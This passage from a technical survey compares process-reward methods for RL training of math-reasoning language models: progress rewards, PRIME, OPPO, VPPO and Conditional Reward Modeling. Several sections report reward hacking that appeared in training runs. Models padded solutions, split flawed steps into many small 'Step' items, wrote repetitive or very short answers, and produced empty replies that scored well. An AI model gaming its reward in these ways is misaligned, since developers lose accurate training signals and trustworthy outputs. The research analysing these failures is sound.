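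Using values instead can fail, and they give a small example. A policy first picks one of two routes, and then a second step. After route 1 the better second step earns 1 and the worse one 0. After route 2 they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ always takes the worse second step, so under $\mu$ route 1 is worth 0 and route 2 is worth 1/2. The table gives the totals when the trained policy takes the better second step:

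| Reward | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Values under μ, added up | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Advantages under μ, added up | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on values leads the model to choose route 2 and lose a third of the achievable reward, because route 2's expected reward is counted twice, once when the model arrives and again when the second step earns it. This matters in practice because many automatically trained PRMs score a step by how often continuations from it succeed, which is a value.

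A learned advantage is never exact, and the guarantee weakens as the number of steps and another coverage coefficient, taken over all policies, grow. If training pushes the model toward text that the scorer gets wrong, that coefficient becomes large, so the theorem doesn't protect against reward hacking.

### Progress rewards and the choice of prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for the change it makes in the success rate of a different policy $\mu$, which they call the *prover*. Their policy gradient gives step $a_t$ the credit

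$$Q^\pi(h_t, a_t) + \alpha\, A^\mu(h_t, a_t),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the chance that the model being trained succeeds after the step, $A^\mu$ is the prover's advantage, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward.

If the prover is the model itself, the progress reward only rescales the outcome credit, which becomes $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$ apart from a baseline. A different prover helps only if its success rate changes at the right steps. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so both have advantages near zero.

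One kind of prover they consider is *Best-of-K*, which writes $K$ solutions and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, given a perfect checker. Suppose a useful step raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.06. The step's advantage under the model itself is 0.04. With $K = 16$, the prover's success rate rises from 0.28 to 0.63, an advantage of 0.35. With $K = 256$, it rises from 0.994 to nearly 1, an advantage of 0.006. They found that provers with $K$ above 1 but not too large improved the model most.

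A Best-of-K version of the current model always ranks possible next steps in the same order as the model, since $1-(1-p)^K$ rises with $p$. An unrelated prover might rank them differently, and training could then favor a step that makes the model less accurate, just as SHAPE can favor a quick estimate over a careful plan. Setlur and colleagues therefore want a prover that clearly separates the model's steps and whose advantages correlate with the model's own. A prover weaker than the model can meet both conditions.

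With progress rewards, the total reward is therefore $(1+\alpha)R$ minus a constant, so maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing $R$. But each step's credit includes only its own $A^\mu$, not the later ones that would cancel the prover's effect. This makes the estimator biased by design, and a badly chosen prover can bias it enough to change the policy that training produces.

In practice, a trained model called the *process advantage verifier* predicts the prover's advantages. It is trained on continuations sampled from the prover at points along complete solutions. Setlur and colleagues used it to train Gemma 2 models with reinforcement learning, and report five to six times the sample efficiency of an outcome reward model and more than 6% higher accuracy. Earlier automated PRMs had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%. When the verifier guided a search at test time, accuracy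 was over 8% higher than when an outcome model ranked complete solutions. The efficiency figure doesn't include the continuations sampled to train the verifier.

The evidence on reward hacking is mostly indirect. Restating the question doesn't change a capable prover's chances of success, so the step gets an advantage of 0, whereas a value-based reward would give it a large bonus each time. This protection depends on the quality of the verifier's predictions. The gains in accuracy suggest that the model didn't seriously exploit the reward in those runs.

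### PRIME: a reward from two models' probabilities

PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2025, needs no continuations and no prover. It takes its step rewards from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), where a reward model is simply a second language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its score for a whole solution is a log-ratio of probabilities, which splits into one term per token:

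$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Training applies a sigmoid to $r_\phi(y)$ and fits the resulting probability to the 0-or-1 outcome. Each term of the sum is then the reward for its token.

To see what a term measures, take a prefix $h$ and average $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ over the ways the reference model might finish it. That exponential is just the ratio $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference probabilities of the continuations cancel, and the probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives them add up to 1. What remains is the ratio for the prefix:

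$$q(h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid h\big] = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}.$$

So $q$ is a kind of value, and a token's reward is the change in $q$, $q(h_{t+1}) - q(h_t)$. *AgentRM* (2025), which trains such models for agent tasks, writes the reward in this form.

This value averages over the reference model's continuations, and the exponential gives more weight to the best ones, so it isn't the chance of success under the current model. With $\beta = 0.05$, two equally likely continuations that score +0.1 and −0.1 give a $q$ of +0.07, not 0. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also points out that training fits only the score of the complete solution, but the method then scores prefixes. Zhang considers such probability ratios proxies for credit until someone calibrates them against real continuations.

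Adding these rewards to $R$ changes the objective. They telescope to $r_\phi(y)$, which differs between finished solutions, so the final potential isn't constant. Padding can raise or lower the total reward, depending on which model the extra tokens are sampled from. At any position, the average reward is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence between the two models for a token sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is zero or less, and $+\beta$ times a KL divergence for one sampled from $\pi_\phi$, which is zero or more. A policy that learns to write like the reward model could therefore increase its total reward by writing longer solutions.

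PRIME guards against exploits of the reward model $\pi_\phi$ by continuing to train it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how each batch of solutions that trains the policy also updates $\pi_\phi$, using the same checked outcomes. If the policy starts producing wrong solutions that score well, the next update labels them 0 and their scores fall. This correction requires a checked answer for every training problem, and it is weaker against correct but padded solutions, because they are labeled 1.

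Zhang and colleagues included PRIME in tests of their own scorer, Conditional Reward Modeling. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for PURE, which also used checked answers. Zhang and colleagues also used the log-ratio model, without updating it, to guide a search that keeps and extends the most promising partial solutions. With 100 samples per problem and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, its best accuracy on MATH problems was 47.5%, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary outcome reward model. In Singh and colleagues' gradient test, a PRIME-style control was also no better than shuffled credit.

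*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports more positive results. Its models beat the baselines on MATH, and extra training on step labels brought no further gain. The results may disagree because the tests rely on different scores. Ranking finished solutions can use the total score, which training fits directly, while guiding a search depends on the scores of prefixes.

### Log-ratios without a reward model

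*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar log-ratio without training a reward model. Its ratio $\lambda_t$ (not GAE's $\lambda$) is the probability of a token when the model is given the correct answer, divided by its probability when the model isn't. The method adds $\log\lambda_t$ to the log-odds of success at each token, and the token's credit is the resulting change in the estimated chance of success, $V$. For small changes this is about $V(1-V)\log\lambda_t$, so for a given $\lambda_t$ credit is largest where success is most uncertain. With exact ratios, the credits would add up to $R$ minus the initial chance of success.

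The log-odds formula divides the token's probability in successful solutions by its probability in failed ones. OPPO instead divides by the model's ordinary probability for the token. Suppose $V = 0.5$ and a token has probability 0.6 in successes and 0.2 in failures, so 0.4 overall. The correct new value is 0.75, but OPPO's formula gives 0.6. Multiplying $V$ by the ratio $0.6/0.4$ would give 0.75, but the product could exceed 1 if the ratio were inexact.

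The raw credit estimates the advantage for the same objective. The version used in training gives every token's credit the same sign as the solution's outcome, so a sound step in a failed solution can't get positive credit. Li and colleagues report gains over GRPO and similar methods of up to 6.0 points on AMC problems and 5.2 on the 2024 AIME.

### Penalizing only from the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, instead give positive credit to the sound part of a failed solution. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a fixed PRM only to find the first error. That task has benchmarks with known answers, but no one knows the right score for a step.

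The PRM found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, and these good prefixes made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. On 8 problems, all 32 solutions were wrong, but at least one good prefix led to a correct answer when the model continued it 32 times. The comparison favors the prefixes, since continuing up to 32 prefixes 32 times each gives the model as many as 1,024 attempts per problem, compared with 32 from scratch.

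A correct solution still earns 1. A wrong one earns $\alpha = 0.5$ at the end of its good prefix, so every token up to there gets 0.5 and every token after it gets 0. The method then subtracts the group's average and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If good prefixes make up 34% of the tokens in wrong solutions, groups of eight get the following credit:

| Correct solutions | Correct solution | Wrong solution, before the error | Wrong solution, from the error on |
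|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.62 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from the group with no correct solutions. In the last group, the good prefix gets negative credit because the model usually does better than 0.5. Liu and colleagues recommend setting such negative values to zero for a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

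VPPO changes the objective from maximizing correct answers to one that also favors steps the PRM accepts. Let $q$ be the chance of a correct answer after some step, with no earlier error. The step's average credit before the baseline is $q + 0.5(1-q)$ if the PRM accepts it and $q$ if the PRM would flag it. A sound step with $q = 0.2$ therefore averages 0.6, more than a flagged step with $q = 0.5$. Some people may want this preference for sound reasoning, but the PRM never examines correct solutions, so a Miracle Step that reaches the right answer still gets full credit.

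Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a tree of $H$ steps with two choices at each and a single correct path. Learning from outcomes takes at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, because a random policy almost never finds the path. With rewards for the correct prefix, the number of samples grows only slightly faster than $H$. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, since data from a random policy in this tree have a coverage coefficient of $2^H$. But the theorem assumes a detector that can already identify the correct path. Before the first success, outcomes from the same problem can't be used to train such a detector, so it would have to learn from other problems.

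These are the results for three Qwen3 models. The middle columns average accuracy over eight benchmarks, and the last two give the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Model | GRPO | VPPO | GRPO, 128 attempts | VPPO, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 33.7% | 35.4% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| 8B base | 36.6% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| 4B, instruction-trained | 42.9% | 44.8% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

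Each training step took about 10% longer than with GRPO. Averaging PRM scores into the reward for the whole solution did worse than GRPO on all three models. The gain on the 8-billion-parameter model depends heavily on one contest, the February 2025 HMMT, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks is half a percentage point.

The model also learned to exploit the prefix reward. VPPO identifies steps by the literal marker "Step" and a number. When every token before the first error was rewarded, the number of steps rose sharply. Liu and colleagues explain that a model can split one large flawed step into many small ones, most of which contain no error and so count as part of the good prefix. To counter this, they withhold the reward from the end of the prefix, for as many tokens as the question contains. This greatly reduced the number of steps and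 raised the average for the 4B base model from 34.4% to 35.4%. Withholding the reward from a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%. There is no theoretical reason to choose the length of the question, and Liu and colleagues list the problem as a limitation.

On 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors, the PRM found the exact step in 63% of cases, placed the error too early in 25% and too late in 7%, and found no error in the rest. VPPO rewards a wrong step only when the PRM places the error too late. If the PRM finds no error in a wrong solution, VPPO gives no prefix reward, so the empty sentence that earned a perfect PRM score in experiments by Tiwari and colleagues would get none. A sound opening step followed by an obvious mistake would still earn half as much as a correct answer.

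### Conditional Reward Modeling

The scorer that Zhang and colleagues propose builds the first error into the reward itself. Let $h(t)$ be the probability that step $t$ is where the solution goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h(t))$. These rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, the logarithm of the estimated chance that the final answer is correct. No reward is ever positive, so extra steps can't raise the total, as with Clip.

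Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, but the guarantee doesn't carry over, because the final potential $\log S(T)$ differs between solutions. When they train without checked answers, this final potential is the whole objective. Even if $S(T)$ is estimated correctly, the logarithm makes that objective different from accuracy. Suppose a policy's solutions have an $S(T)$ of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. It solves half its problems and averages a reward of −2.3. A policy whose solutions all have an $S(T)$ of 0.2 solves a fifth of its problems but averages −1.6.

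They tested resistance to hacking by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone. With an ordinary PRM, and with a scorer trained to rank steps, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. The model wrote long answers made up almost entirely of repetition. With the conditional reward, accuracy kept improving and the model more often wrote phrases such as "let's check". These are the averages over the six benchmarks:

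| Scorer | Without checked answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| Ranking scorer | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional reward | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The margins are less certain than they look. On the 2024 AIME, the conditional reward's 16.7-point lead over PURE is five problems out of 30, and adding checked answers lowered the conditional reward's score by three problems.

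Further runs suggest that the logarithm is needed to prevent reward hacking but isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded $1-h(t)$ instead of its logarithm, the model soon learned to exploit the reward by giving very short answers, and its average accuracy was 36.8%. The short answers are hard to explain, because a sum of positive scores should favor more steps. Taking logarithms of the other two scorers' outputs also led to very short answers and low accuracy. That result is easier to explain, because fewer steps mean fewer penalties.

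The test covers repetitive replies better than empty ones. A reply that contains no error could have an $S(T)$ close to 1, and so a reward close to the maximum of 0, if the scorer hasn't learned that a reply without an answer is wrong. The model didn't find this exploit in the reported runs, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe searching for such replies directly. Tiwari and colleagues did so with other PRMs.

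The scorer also has to be trained on more than final outcomes. Its training data, Math-Shepherd, mark the first error in each wrong solution, using sampled continuations to find it. When Zhang and colleagues removed these marks and kept only the outcomes, using the scorer to pick the best of 128 solutions gave 38.2% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with 56.6% with all the marks. The outcome-only scorer did better when picking from 8 solutions (47.0%), as one would expect if a larger pool led it to select more wrong solutions that happened to score well. Including marks for a tenth of the data raised the accuracy with 128 solutions to 47.6%.
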